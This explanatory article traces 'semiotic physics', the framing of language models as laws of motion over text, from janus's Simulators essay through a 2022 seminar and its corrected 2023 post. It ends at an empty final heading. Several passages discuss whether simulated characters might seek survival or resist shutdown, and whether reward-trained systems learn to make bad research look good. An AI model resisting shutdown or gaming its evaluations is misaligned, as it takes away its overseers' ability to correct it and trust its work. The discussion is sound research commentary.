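# Semiotic physics: the attempt to describe language models as laws of motion over text

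## What does it mean to call a language model a law of motion for text?

Semiotic physics is a way of describing language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, by comparing them to laws of physics. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. A physical law determines a system's next state, or the odds of its possible next states, from its current state. In the comparison, the text so far is the state and the trained model is the law that governs how it changes. A small group of writers developed the idea in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites where people discuss the safety of artificial intelligence. It comes from *Simulators*, a long essay that a writer using the pseudonym janus published on 2 September 2022.

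### How a model continues a text

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into chunks called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens available to a model, at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters.

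For any text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the rule in full. In simplified notation, with z_i for the score of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

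p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop goes on until the program draws a marker for the end of the text or hits a length limit. Only a stretch of recent text counts, the context window, which Krishnamurthy puts at around 100,000 tokens for current models.

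Temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities as the model learned them, and at temperature 0, by convention, it always picks the most likely token, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The letter was" and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: " from" with 2, " blank" with 1 and " late" with 0 (the numbers are invented). At temperature 1, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. To sample a token, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1. It picks " from" if the number is below 0.67, " blank" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and " late" if it is above 0.91. A run that generates 0.31 therefore continues with " from", and one that generates 0.80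 continues with " blank".

| Run and step | Text the model receives | Probabilities | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | The letter was | from 0.67, blank 0.24, late 0.09 | from |
| A, step 2 | The letter was from | her 0.5, the 0.3, Paris 0.2 | her |
| A, step 3 | The letter was from her | brother 0.6, sister 0.3, bank 0.1 | brother |
| B, step 1 | The letter was | from 0.67, blank 0.24, late 0.09 | blank |
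| B, step 2 | The letter was blank | full stop 0.5, comma 0.3, except 0.2 | except |
| B, step 3 | The letter was blank except | for 0.9, that 0.06, where 0.04 | for |

Run A has reached "The letter was from her brother" and run B has reached "The letter was blank except for". Both started from the same prompt and used the same model with the same weights. One random draw separated them, and after it the model had different inputs and so gave different probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives run A a chance of about one in five and run B about one in 23. At temperature 0, every run from this prompt would be run A. At temperature 0.5, the chance of " blank" at the first step falls from 24 to 12 percent, and at temperature 2 it rises to 31 percent.

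Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before they sample, because these tokens are unreliable and occasionally picking one can spoil a text. Strictly speaking, the law of motion is therefore the network together with its sampling settings, and an observation about generated text holds for the settings used to generate it.

People often describe this process as "predicting the next token". *A note on semiotic physics*, metasemi's short companion to the main 2023 post, calls that accurate but incomplete, because the interesting behaviour comes from the loop. The growing text goes back into the model at every step, so it preserves information. metasemi compares it to the tape on which a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's imaginary computer, keeps its working. In run B, the fact that the letter is blank exists only in the text, and the network's own numbers are the same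 as before. Yet the word "blank" affects the odds of everything after it while it stays in the context window. Each token is also a branch point, where a different draw would have led to a different text.

### Base models

Krishnamurthy divides the making of a model into two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the numbers inside the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a collection of documents containing between 1 and 20 trillion tokens. janus uses the sentence "The answer is a question" as an example. It provides four predictions to train on: " answer" after "The", " is" after "The answer", and so on. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. In the second stage, alignment training, developers use human feedback and other methods to make the model helpful, honest and safe to talk to.

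*Simulators* came out about three months before ChatGPT, and janus's experience was with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The base GPT-3 model behaves quite unlike a chat assistant. Given the line "Write a poem about trees", it may well continue with more instructions, as if the line came from a list of school exercises. Given a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a story in which somebody asked the question. Pretraining rewards only plausible continuations of the text, and all of these are plausible.

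A chat assistant answers in much the same voice from one conversation to the next, so people can easily mistake that voice for the model. With a base model such as GPT-3, the voice changes whenever the prompt does. Anyone who spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, as janus had, needed a way to talk about the model, which stayed the same, separately from the changing voices it produced.

### Simulator and simulacrum

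janus's answer was a pair of words. The simulator is the trained model, regarded as a fixed rule that carries any text forward. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is something that appears in the text when the rule runs: a character, an object, a conversation, a process of any kind. In run A the brother is a simulacrum, and so is the woman who received his letter. The network that produced the probabilities is the simulator.

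The essay explains the relation through John Conway's Game of Life (1970), which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all change together in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Gliders appear nowhere in the rules, which also produce blocks that never move and patterns that die out, so a glider's direction and speed are not properties of the rules. janus holds that GPT relates to a piece of text as Conway's rules relate to a glider.

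Conway's rules fit in a sentence and are deterministic, so each starting grid has one future. GPT-3's rule consists of 175 billion numbers learned in training, which nobody can understand just by reading them, and it gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single outcome. In both cases, though, the rule is different in kind from the things it governs. janus thinks people lose sight of this difference when they say that "GPT" believes or wrote something, since the belief or authorship may belong to a character that the prompt produced and a different prompt would have replaced.

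*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) brought the distinction into the academic literature and added the element of chance, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player chooses an object before the first question, but a chat system playing that part need not have chosen one. Many objects fit the conversation so far, and each answer rules some of them out. The paper therefore describes the system as "a simulator that never actually commits to a single, well specified simulacrum". Similarly, the prompt "The letter was" fits many stories, and drawing " blank" ruled out most of them. The paper cautions that this description does not imply that the model contains explicit representations of all these characters.

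### Against the agent, the oracle and the tool

Safety researchers had spent years reasoning about hypothetical advanced AI systems and had sorted them into types. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. janus compared GPT-3 with these types and thought none fitted.

An agent acts to reach a goal. When a trained system is itself an agent, as a chess program is, the agent's goal is the system's goal. GPT-3 can continue a villain's speech and then the speech of the detective chasing him, without the network favouring either, and both characters disappear when the scene ends. janus traces this to pretraining, which scores each prediction against the token that a human writer used. Pretraining does not involve having the model generate text and judging that text by its consequences, so it gives the model no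 incentive to steer towards text that is easier to predict, or to resist shutdown in order to keep predicting. janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

janus objects to the view that GPT-3 is an agent whose only interest is playing roles, because this assumes, without evidence, that there is an agent behind the roles. By the same reasoning, physics would be an agent that cares about moving the universe along correctly. janus attributes a remark of this kind to the essayist Gwern, but later noted that Gwern's actual view was subtler.

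The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the trained network does what its training scored it for and has not picked up some other aim. janus limits the claim to GPT "insofar as it is inner-aligned", but the essay offers no test of whether it is. The second is that training stops at prediction. The later methods that Krishnamurthy reviews include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards whole responses that people would prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a check. Both judge the model's own output by how it turns out, and janus's argument relied on training not doing this. The case against the agent picture is therefore fairly strong for a base model, but a present-day assistant needs a new argument.

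An oracle answers questions truthfully. Pretraining instead rewards realistic continuations, and realistic text is often false, so a model that could produce only truths would be bad at predicting novels or celebrity gossip. janus thought researchers had come to treat models as oracles out of habit, because they tested them on lists of questions with one correct answer each. Such tests leave out the way a model's output becomes part of its input, which lets it generate intermediate steps and reach an answer it would have missed in one go.

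GPT-3 did not fit the category of tool, because a tool serves a specific task, as a map application does, and GPT-3 had none. People could use it as a tool or coax it into acting like an oracle or an agent, but janus regarded each of these as something a prompt can bring out. The same goes for the genie, Bostrom's name for a system that carries out commands.

If ability belongs partly to the simulacrum, a weak answer from a language model shows the limits of one simulacrum under one prompt, and the model may be capable of better. janus compares this to two people who sit the same exam, one of whom fails. The laws of physics governed both students' pens, but nobody concludes from the failure that those laws have not mastered the course material. janus had some evidence that prompts could bring out better answers. One user got a correct answer out of GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a supersmart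 version of itself. In published experiments that changed only the prompt, writing it as Python code raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400 percent, and reordering the worked examples raised benchmark accuracy by up to 30 percent.

These results support the modest claim that a single prompt is a poor measure of a model, but they don't show how far the model's ability extends beyond its best measured score. The distinction between model and character also lets a defender blame any failure on the choice of character. One successful prompt shows that the model can do a task, while even a hundred failures don't completely rule it out. The model still has limits, because no character can be more capable than the network that produces it.

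### The subject of semiotic physics

Distinguishing the rule from the characters does not explain why a given prompt brings out one character rather than another, or why a story turns the way it does. Jan K set out semiotic physics in a January 2023 post, written after a seminar series on janus's essay. The post began by admitting that nobody could explain why GPT produces the exact completion it does, identify which properties of a text predict how it will continue, or reliably change those properties to get a desired result. Jan K thought it didn't help to say that a token was drawn at random or implied by the training data, because this is true of every completion and so doesn't explain any particular one.

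Semiotic physics, in the sense of the 2023 post, is the study of how signs behave in the text that a model such as GPT generates, and of the basic "forces and laws" behind that behaviour. "Semiotic" comes from semiotics, the study of signs, and it applies because a reader takes the tokens to stand for whatever the text is about. "Physics" refers both to the comparison with physical laws and to the method, which is to watch many texts unfold from many starting points and try to infer regularities that predict how the next one will go. The laws would describe the output, for example which openings lead different continuations towards the same ending, or how soon two nearly identical prompts produce unrelated texts. Jan K hoped that such laws would eventually answer the three questions, but the post concedes that the theory as it stood could not do so in any detail.

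## Who started the semiotic physics programme, and how far did it get?

The ideas behind semiotic physics came mostly from janus, who dates them to about two years before *Simulators*, roughly when OpenAI released GPT-3. A seminar group named them and added some mathematics in late 2022. The group published one post in January 2023, and Jan K corrected it seven weeks later. Very few people have used the mathematics since.

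### Branching texts

Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or to an engine that could drive them. janus's 2021 blog post "Language models are multiverse generators", published on generative.ink, compares a language model to the laws of a quantum multiverse. The comparison rests on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In this interpretation, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each on its own branch of the universe, and any one observer sees only one branch.

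In this picture the branches are all the texts that could follow a prompt, and sampling selects one of them. If "The letter was" had three possible tokens at each of three steps, as in the invented example of runs A and B, there would be 27 possible continuations, including those two runs. With a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there would be 125 trillion over three steps, nearly all of them gibberish with a tiny probability.

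The LessWrong user who shared the post there, in *Link to language models are multiverse generators*, calls the analogy a "playful metaphysical frame" and thinks it partly inspired Loom, a tool janus introduced in the original post. Loom is an editor that lets people ask the model for several continuations of the same text, compare them, follow one, and later go back to any earlier point to try a different branch.

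Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed the same framework in an academic paper that February. They argue that it also fits human imagination and is central to how people read and write fiction. They call for interfaces that let writers explore branching stories, and they discuss what they learned from building and testing one with GPT-3. The paper is about how people and models can write together and doesn't discuss safety research.

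A LessWrong commenter who liked the multiverse framing and found Loom interesting still doubted that the framing was worth much, because many systems have a large number of possible next steps, including chess programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero. The commenter argued that an essay called "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" would read almost the same but seem far less profound, because people read meaning into sentences more easily than into chess moves. This objection to the framing is fair, since branching alone doesn't set language models apart. Loom is still useful, because semiotic physics depends on comparing many continuations of the same text, and Loom made that easy to do by hand. Jan K later listed the "Loom multiverse" among his examples of chaotic sequences, which are texts whose small variations lead to very different continuations.

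The group returned to the multiverse image in a footnote to the 2023 post, noting that each sampling step adds information that neither the prompt nor the model determined in advance. The rarer the token, the more it adds. In run B, drawing " blank", which had a probability of 24 percent, added about 2 bits, while in run A, drawing " from", at 67 percent, added about 0.6. The group called these "gratuitous indexical bits", gratuitous because nothing caused that particular outcome and indexical because they identify which branch the text is on.

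The footnote accepts that there may be no better answer to why a model wrote something than that it was possible. This bears on Jan K's first question, why GPT produces the exact completion it does, because at a temperature above 0 the completion always depends partly on chance. A law of semiotic physics could explain why " blank" had a probability of about one in four, but not why it was sampled on that occasion.

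### A draft written with GPT-3

janus first tried to avoid writing the simulator essay by hand. The plan was to give GPT-3 an outline and let it produce the prose, and the result is an early draft that also bears the title *Simulators*. The outline goes through the existing categories of AI, finds that GPT doesn't fit them, and then describes it as "More like a semantic physics than an agent". Under that heading janus explains that GPT learns a very general "transition rule", which governs how sequences of many kinds develop, including sequences that never occurred in its training data. The term "transition rule" later became one of the formal definitions in the 2023 post.

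In the draft, janus also considers behaviour cloning, a description of GPT that many machine learning researchers would have found natural. Behaviour cloning means training a system to copy what a demonstrator does, as a driving program might learn from recordings of a human driver. janus accepts that the term is technically correct for GPT but thinks it misleading, because the training data contains countless agents and many things that aren't agents. In the outline, janus therefore writes of cloning "a universe" instead of a single demonstrator.

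The word "copy" also suggests something no better than the original. janus's counterexample is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that treats decisions as a sequence to predict. It can learn from random behaviour and still produce purposeful behaviour when prompted for a good result, because the random examples contain information about which actions lead where. The best reason to prefer a word like "physics" is that what the model learns is supposed to cover cases missing from its examples, as a law of nature covers experiments nobody has done yet.

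The page with the draft records that janus contributed about 197 bits to the 1,455-token text by choosing among GPT-3's suggestions. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so janus made the equivalent of one such choice about every seven tokens. Writing in Loom works this way, with the model proposing branches and a person picking among them.

janus put some of GPT-3's passages into the published essay and marked them with a different text style. One of them describes GPT's computation as "more like a disembodied dynamical law" than a mind that aims at a particular outcome. GPT-3 therefore wrote one of the essay's most direct statements of the comparison with physics. The idea was janus's, since the outline that served as the prompt already contained the semantic physics and the transition rule.

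janus wrote the essay while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and published the finished version on 2 September 2022. It doesn't contain the phrase "semiotic physics". The closest it comes is saying that models trained purely to predict have an incentive to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics of the training distribution". The idea does appear in the original essay, as metasemi writes in *a note on semiotic physics*, but the name came later. The seminar's draft and its published post both introduce it as "what we call" semiotic physics.

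A reader with a background in linguistics later questioned the choice of "semiotic". Semiotics has its own technical distinctions, such as the division of signs into symbols (like words), icons (like portraits) and indices (like smoke, which is an index of fire). The reader saw nothing in the seminar's posts that relied on any of this, and asked why the group had not simply talked about language. The reader has a point about the two propositions, which concern only sequences of tokens and their probabilities and would hold even if the sequences were meaningless. Some of the post's later definitions do involve meaning. For example, the definition of chaotic sequences depends on how close two texts are in meaning. But Jan K suggests measuring that closeness with ordinary software that turns text into vectors, not with anything from semiotics.

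janus meant the essay to be the first of a series, and promised that the next post would be "all about the physics analogy". In the end the seminar published on that subject first.

### The seminar

The seminar met for several months in the second half of 2022. Four of the people involved appear in the published discussion. Jan K wrote up the mathematics and answered readers' objections, janus described how the group worked, and metasemi and Michael Oesterle argued with Jan K over the definitions before the post came out. The organisers say on *Simulator seminar sequence*, the page that collects the group's posts, that they wanted to find the theory's central structures and open problems and encourage research on them. They asked people to read the posts as incomplete notes.

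The participants began from five assumptions, which appear in an early form in *Background and shared assumptions*, a draft on the note-sharing site Notion. They assumed that aligning AI, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, is crucial and becomes more urgent as the systems improve. They thought much of the work is what some safety researchers call deconfusion, which means replacing muddled concepts with clear ones that can be turned into mathematics, then algorithms, then working systems. They considered the problem unusually hard because it concerns systems that don't exist yet, but thought researchers should still learn from existing systems, above all GPT. They also thought AI itself might help solve the problem.

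Members believed these five claims to different degrees. They agreed to put off arguing about them so that the meetings could make progress, and invited readers to question them all. The published version went further than the draft on one point, calling it more plausible than not that GPT would be a core component of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

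The assumption about deconfusion explains why a group interested in safety spent its time defining trajectories. Semiotic physics was an attempt to move *Simulators* from philosophy to mathematics. The group also assumed that AI could help with alignment research, and it hoped to use the mathematics to make a model simulate that research.

That hope predates the seminar. janus's essay reprints a short 2019 post by the LessWrong user Gurkenglas, who imagined a successor to GPT-2 writing one half of a conversation while a human judge wrote the other. Gurkenglas argued that if the judge could not tell the model from a person, people could immediately use the model to simulate a large hierarchy of safety researchers who consult one another and work on the problem.

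The crudest form of the seminar's version would be to give a powerful model the prompt "the solution to the alignment problem is" and see what it writes. The group thought this would fail because, among other reasons, models make things up, their reasoning was generally weak, and nobody knew how to steer a simulation reliably. The group intended to use a foundation of theorems and experiments to build simulations that do produce useful research. Even then, it preferred to use them to support human thinking rather than replace it.

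The group gave reasons for expecting simulators to be safer than agents for this purpose. One concerned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A system rewarded for research that looks good may learn to make bad research look good, whereas a system trained to predict text has no such reward to optimise. This argument, like janus's case against the agent picture, holds only for base models. The group knew that further training could weaken the simulator property, and it gave the effect of such training very high priority.

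Another reason was that neither the simulator nor its characters try to survive by default, so people need worry less about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist them. Under janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, however, a simulator can produce characters with any goal, including survival, and a convincing simulation of an ambitious researcher might well include some ambition. The argument shows that a base model has no survival goal that applies to every prompt, but not what a particular character will do. The group also pointed out that one simulator can run many characters together and so offer several views of a problem, which is harder to dispute.

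Some people suspected that building a simulation that reliably does good alignment research is as hard as solving alignment. The group acknowledged the worry and did not claim to have an answer. One reader rejected the whole emphasis on AI assistance. The reader had used ChatGPT for writing but considered it a convenience comparable to Google or Wikipedia. The reader also quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who warns against leaving the hard parts of the problem to a future AI because, when such a plan fails, the people who followed it have spent years without getting closer to solving those parts.

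janus replied from experience. GPT-3 had transformed janus's own work, though only after months of learning how to direct it and with unusual tools that kept a person involved at every step. janus also expected AI to be superhuman at many things quite soon. The two were partly talking about different things, since the reader was judging a chat assistant straight out of the box and janus was describing hundreds of hours with a base model. As evidence that GPT could contribute, janus mentioned the seminar's own posts.

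### How the post was written

The group used a language model to summarise the transcript of a seminar session, then used one to write parts of the post from the summaries. People reviewed and edited the result for conceptual accuracy but left many of its oddities in place. Jan K disclosed this at the top of the post. In the exchange with the sceptical reader, janus added that GPT had come up with some of the propositions and proof sketches, but neither janus nor Jan K said which ones.

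In a draft of the post, also on Notion, semiotic physics "provides partial answers" to the first two of the three opening questions. The published version claims only the "potential" for partial answers. It also omits a passage from the draft that relates the subject to speculation about the real universe, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is itself a mathematical structure.

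Both versions use the same example of a text that nobody could properly explain. It is a greentext, a story told in short lines in the style of internet message boards, that GPT wrote about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The narrator is a lawyer who gets a call in the middle of the night from a frantic Google employee, who says that LaMDA has become sentient and wants legal representation.

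Jan K published the post on 3 January 2023, and readers soon found mistakes in the mathematics. One commenter gave a simple counterexample to the first proposition, and another could not tell what the second was supposed to claim. Jan K had jokingly left the proof of the second proposition to the reader as an exercise. A footnote that is still in the post, and probably belonged to that line, contains a serious request for someone to work out the exact conditions and an admission that "the proof eludes us at this time".

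Other readers objected to the vocabulary, especially to calling a single token the "state" of the system when the next step depends on all the preceding text. Jan K replied that metasemi and Oesterle had made the same objection before publication. Jan K had kept the definition because it made the mathematics cleaner and fitted a geometric intuition, and offered to concede if someone gave a compelling argument against it.

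About a month after publication, a mathematician complained that the errors were still there and that it would be embarrassing to show others the post and admit to taking it seriously. On 21 February 2023, Jan K published a revised version that restated both propositions and included a proof of the second. Jan K took full responsibility, regretted that the mistakes had distracted people from the broader argument, and apologised in the comments for wasting readers' time.

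Nobody has said whether GPT proposed the faulty statements, and people reviewed the text before publication, so the record doesn't support blaming the language model. The episode is still awkward for a group that hoped to get reliable research out of simulations, because GPT helped produce the theory and the editors missed errors that strangers on the internet then found. But this is one case with 2022 models, so it is weak evidence of how well the method could work with better models or more careful checking.

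The post invited readers who disliked mathematics to skip its central section, and metasemi wrote *a note on semiotic physics* to explain the concept without the formulas. The note treats "physics" as an analogy and credits everything in it, apart from any mistakes, to janus and Jan K. It came out after the post of 3 January and probably before the correction. The revised post recommends it for the conceptual and philosophical side.

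### After the correction

Even after the revision, Jan K ended the post by writing that the series would not dwell on semiotic physics for long and that the next article would be about "evidential simulations". The idea comes from janus's essay, which calls GPT "evidential" because a prompt is incomplete and the model has to treat it as evidence about what it might be part of. Physical laws lack this property, as do the rules of the Game of Life, which act on a complete grid. Given "The letter was", the model must in effect estimate how likely the words are to open a love story, a police report or a grammar exercise, and predict accordingly.

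Because of this difference, the law of motion in semiotic physics has to contain a great deal of knowledge about what the words refer to. The article on evidential simulations might have dealt with that, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared.

Jan K had also invited other people to continue the mathematics. The post suggests several results from the theory of dynamical systems that might carry over, including the Poincaré recurrence theorem. In physics, this theorem states that a system of constant energy in a closed container will eventually return arbitrarily close to almost any state it has been in. The post also proposes estimating how fast texts drift apart by running the same prompt many times, with different random draws or slight changes to the wording. Anyone with access to a model could do this experiment, but the group did not publish such an estimate.

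janus went on to the practical side of the programme. In the reply to the sceptical reader, janus had promised to publish a lot more about working with GPT, and in February 2023 NicholasKees and janus published *Cyborgism*, a long post on using models to speed up alignment research while a person keeps control of the direction. It has more in common with Loom than with the propositions.

In a review of *Simulators* written after *Role-Play with Large Language Models* was published in *Nature*, janus explained why there had been so little follow-up on LessWrong. Other people had pressed janus to write the essay, and janus lacked the motivation to write much more. Readers kept asking janus to defend ideas that were mostly two years old when the essay came out, which janus found uninteresting. The review lists work that janus would still like to see, some of which janus and others had partly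 attempted in published and unpublished work. The first item, which had also been the seminar's aim a year earlier, is to make the analogy with physics and dynamical systems more precise, including where it breaks down.

A search for later citations, up to October 2026, found almost nothing that uses the formalism. *AI, Semiotic Physics, and the Opcodes of Story World*, a newsletter essay Arbesman wrote after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, picks up the term but focuses on what knowledge of stories might reveal about language models. A later conference paper on alignment cites the seminar's 2023 work to support the view that GPT models simulate the world, which is the claim made in *Simulators* and doesn't depend on the propositions. The 2023 argument known as the Waluigi effect, about well-behaved characters that flip into their opposites, uses the word "attractor" in much the same informal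 way.

No known paper or post proves further results from the group's definitions or tests the two propositions on a model. Citation indexes cover forum posts poorly, so some may exist.

The word "simulator" spread much further than the formalism, and academic papers and forum discussions use it regularly. Some of this would have happened without janus, who noted in the essay that the paper *Social Simulacra* had described GPT in similar terms. The word is also easier to adopt than the formalism, which requires learning a set of definitions. The first published version of those definitions contained errors, and their main author had already announced a change of subject.

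The timing was also poor. The theory describes base models, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT about five weeks before the post appeared, and from then on most people who used a language model used an assistant.

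## Is "physics" an analogy or a claim about how models work?

The people who developed semiotic physics meant "physics" as an analogy. metasemi calls it a misconception to think that the world in a model's texts approximates the real one, since GPT will continue a scene in which Harry Potter casts a spell as readily as one in which an engineer designs a bridge. Some later writers claim more. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, builds a mathematical model on the assumption that training on prediction produces "entities that internally represent possible configurations of real-world systems". This assumption is about what happens inside a network, so it could be false, whereas an analogy only has to be useful.

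### The comparison with quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a set of numbers called amplitudes, one for each configuration the system could be in. The time evolution operator carries the state forward in time according to the Schrödinger equation, and chance plays no part until someone measures the system. A measurement gives a single result, with odds that depend on the amplitudes, and physicists often call this the collapse of the wavefunction. In an unpublished text that metasemi quotes, janus compares GPT to the operator, sampling to the collapse, and a generated text to one branch of Everett's multiverse. metasemi adds that tokens are the "elementary particles".

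GPT resembles the time evolution operator in quantum mechanics because it is a fixed rule that carries a state forward. janus calls it an indeterministic operator, but chance enters only when the program running GPT samples a token, just as it enters textbook quantum mechanics only at a measurement. The comparison therefore fits better than janus's wording suggests.

Jan K points out that the Schrödinger equation is linear, meaning that a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of their futures, whereas GPT's network is highly nonlinear. But the comparison is mismatched, because the network acts on one text at a time and the equation acts on all possible configurations together. GPT's step is also linear when applied to a probability distribution over texts. If a coin toss decides between two prompts, the probability of any continuation is the average of its probabilities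 under each prompt.

Sampling resembles quantum collapse because one of several possible outcomes becomes actual and affects everything after it. But it lacks interference. Quantum amplitudes can cancel one another, which is why light passing through two slits leaves dark bands in places that either slit alone would light up. The probabilities of texts only add, so the chance that the word "brother" appears in the first three tokens is the sum of the chances of all the runs that contain it. An ordinary weighted die would supply all the randomness GPT needs. The user can also change the odds by changing the temperature, but no experimenter can change the rule that turns amplitudes into odds.

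A generated text resembles a branch in Everett's interpretation because it has a single history, which the alternatives don't affect. But Everett's other branches are real, while the texts GPT didn't generate are only possibilities unless another run produces them. janus accordingly writes of an "implicit" multiverse. Everett also proposed his interpretation to do without collapse, so janus's sentence combines ideas from rival accounts of measurement. This is fine in an analogy, but someone who meant it literally would have to choose one account.

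The comparison between tokens and particles is the loosest. Generated text is made entirely of tokens, and the things people care about appear at a larger scale, like stars in nature or characters in a story. But particles move and act on each other, whereas a token stays where the program put it. Physicists usually count 17 kinds of elementary particle and describe them by a few properties such as mass and charge. GPT-2 has 50,257 kinds of token, which engineers chose, and no short list of properties determines how each one affects the text after it.

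### A small state and a vast law

The writers themselves noted a difference in scale between language models and the physical universe. In a post, Jan K estimates that GPT-2, which can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, has about 10^4814 possible states, while the universe, counting the position and velocity of every atom, has between 10^(10^77) and 10^(10^81). Written out in full, GPT-2's number would have 4,815 digits and the universe's at least 10^77.

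GPT's law of motion is much larger than its state. GPT-3 has the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so its whole state fits into about 4 kilobytes, while the network that serves as its law takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The Schrödinger equation fits on one line, although a physicist has to fill in the forces for each system. metasemi doesn't expect anyone to find a one-line law for GPT, because that would mean an enormous network's behaviour could be compressed to almost nothing.

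The law has to be large because of what linguists call displaced reference, the use of signs to refer to things that aren't present. Physical laws act directly on the things they govern, but GPT has to predict text that depended on brains, families and post offices, none of which are in its input. The seminar group's example is the name "Donald Trump", which takes only a few tokens to write but refers to a man who would take a library to describe. Very little of that description is in the prompt, so most of it has to come from the network.

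This limits janus's comparison with two students taking the same exam. In the real world, everything a student knows is in the student's brain, which is part of the state, and the laws of physics contain no course material. A prompt that begins "The top student in the class wrote" contains no course material either, but the law supplies it. janus acknowledged that laws and configurations play different roles in the two cases and left the subject for the next post. The comparison therefore doesn't show that knowledge belongs only to the characters.

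The method differs too, because physicists have to infer laws from observations, whereas anyone who has a model's weights already has its exact law, in a form no person can understand. A semiotic physicist is therefore looking for a shorter description of that law, and there may not be one.

### If a model learned real physics

A footnote to the 2023 post asks whether a GPT-like model whose predictions kept improving would eventually calculate the Schrödinger equation step by step. The argument in favour is that the equation is probably close to the true rule behind the physical universe, so reproducing it should give the best possible predictions. This would apply even to lies and fantasy novels, because the brains that produce them obey the equation. The arguments against are that other rules may fit the same observations, that the equation may not be the most efficient of them, and that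 the calculation would take an infeasible amount of computation. The equation also takes a quantum state as input, whereas GPT receives text, so the model would have to consider every quantum state that could have led to the text, simulate each one forward, and take a weighted average of the tokens that came next.

The group remained unsure about the limit. For the following two to ten years, it expected models to take any shortcut that improved their predictions, so the laws of generated text would differ from those of nature.

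metasemi argues that semiotic physics would stay separate from real physics even if a model did simulate the physical world, including the minds of authors, and predicted text perfectly as a result. Quarks and stars would still be one subject, and tokens and stories another. Some people might then worry that semiotic physics had become pointless, because the simulated physics would explain everything. metasemi answers with a thought experiment. Someone gives you a huge collection of texts and tells you that either a human being or such a model produced it, but not which. If the source was human, you could explain the texts through the meaning of the words, which is more useful than the Schrödinger equation. The model, by assumption, worked by simulating human thinking in detail, so the same explanation would apply to its texts. metasemi concludes that semiotic physics would have converged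 with human semantics, the study of meaning.

Semiotic physics and ordinary physics would remain separate subjects by definition. Semiotic physics is about tokens, so no discovery inside a model could make it a theory of quarks. Simulated physics could still help to predict some text. It would be useless in practice for a novel, but training data also includes text that no human mind composed, such as a weather station's hourly temperatures. The physics of the atmosphere predicts the next temperature much better than human semantics does. The laws of a perfect model's text would therefore probably include some physics.

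The claim about human semantics requires weaker assumptions than metasemi makes. If a model predicted perfectly, its texts would follow the same probabilities as the texts it learned from, so every regularity in human writing would hold for them too. This would be true whatever happened inside the model, even if it contained no simulated brains. But semiotic physics would then have little to study that linguists don't already, because its distinctive subject is the behaviour of imperfect models.

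### Semiotics, physics or linguistics

ejb, the reader who saw nothing in the seminar's posts that depended on semiotics, also expected a defence. Language models handle computer code, mathematics and emojis as well as natural language, so someone might say that they work with signs in general. ejb answered that a text-only model receives all of these as text tokens, which are symbols, and that "linguistics" is already the accepted word for work on such models. A new name makes the work harder for outsiders to follow.

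ejb objected to "physics" too. Computational linguists already model how language changes over time, and ejb thought some of their work, such as Partha Niyogi's on language evolution, was close to physics in style without using the name. Linguistics also already has linguistic tokens as its basic units. Another commenter would have called the subject the "complex dynamics" of language models, since the mathematics comes from the study of complex dynamics.

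metasemi offered a reply, while admitting that it might be naive or evasive. "Physics" was meant to suggest a lower level of analysis, more like studying how neurons fire than like studying language. metasemi conceded that this hardly justified "semiotic", and that people usually call the vectors that represent tokens "semantic". ejb was not convinced about the level, because most work on language models ignores such details and describes high-level behaviour, as linguistics does.

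I think ejb is right here, because metasemi's own note describes semiotic physics as exploring a model through its outputs, in contrast to analysing its architecture and training. Studying firing neurons would be part of analysing the architecture. ejb did come to see more sense in "semiotic" than in "physics", because models that also process images, such as GPT-4, can reason about diagrams to some extent, and a diagram is partly an icon. That defence doesn't apply to the earlier, text-only models the seminar studied.

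### Simulator or predictor

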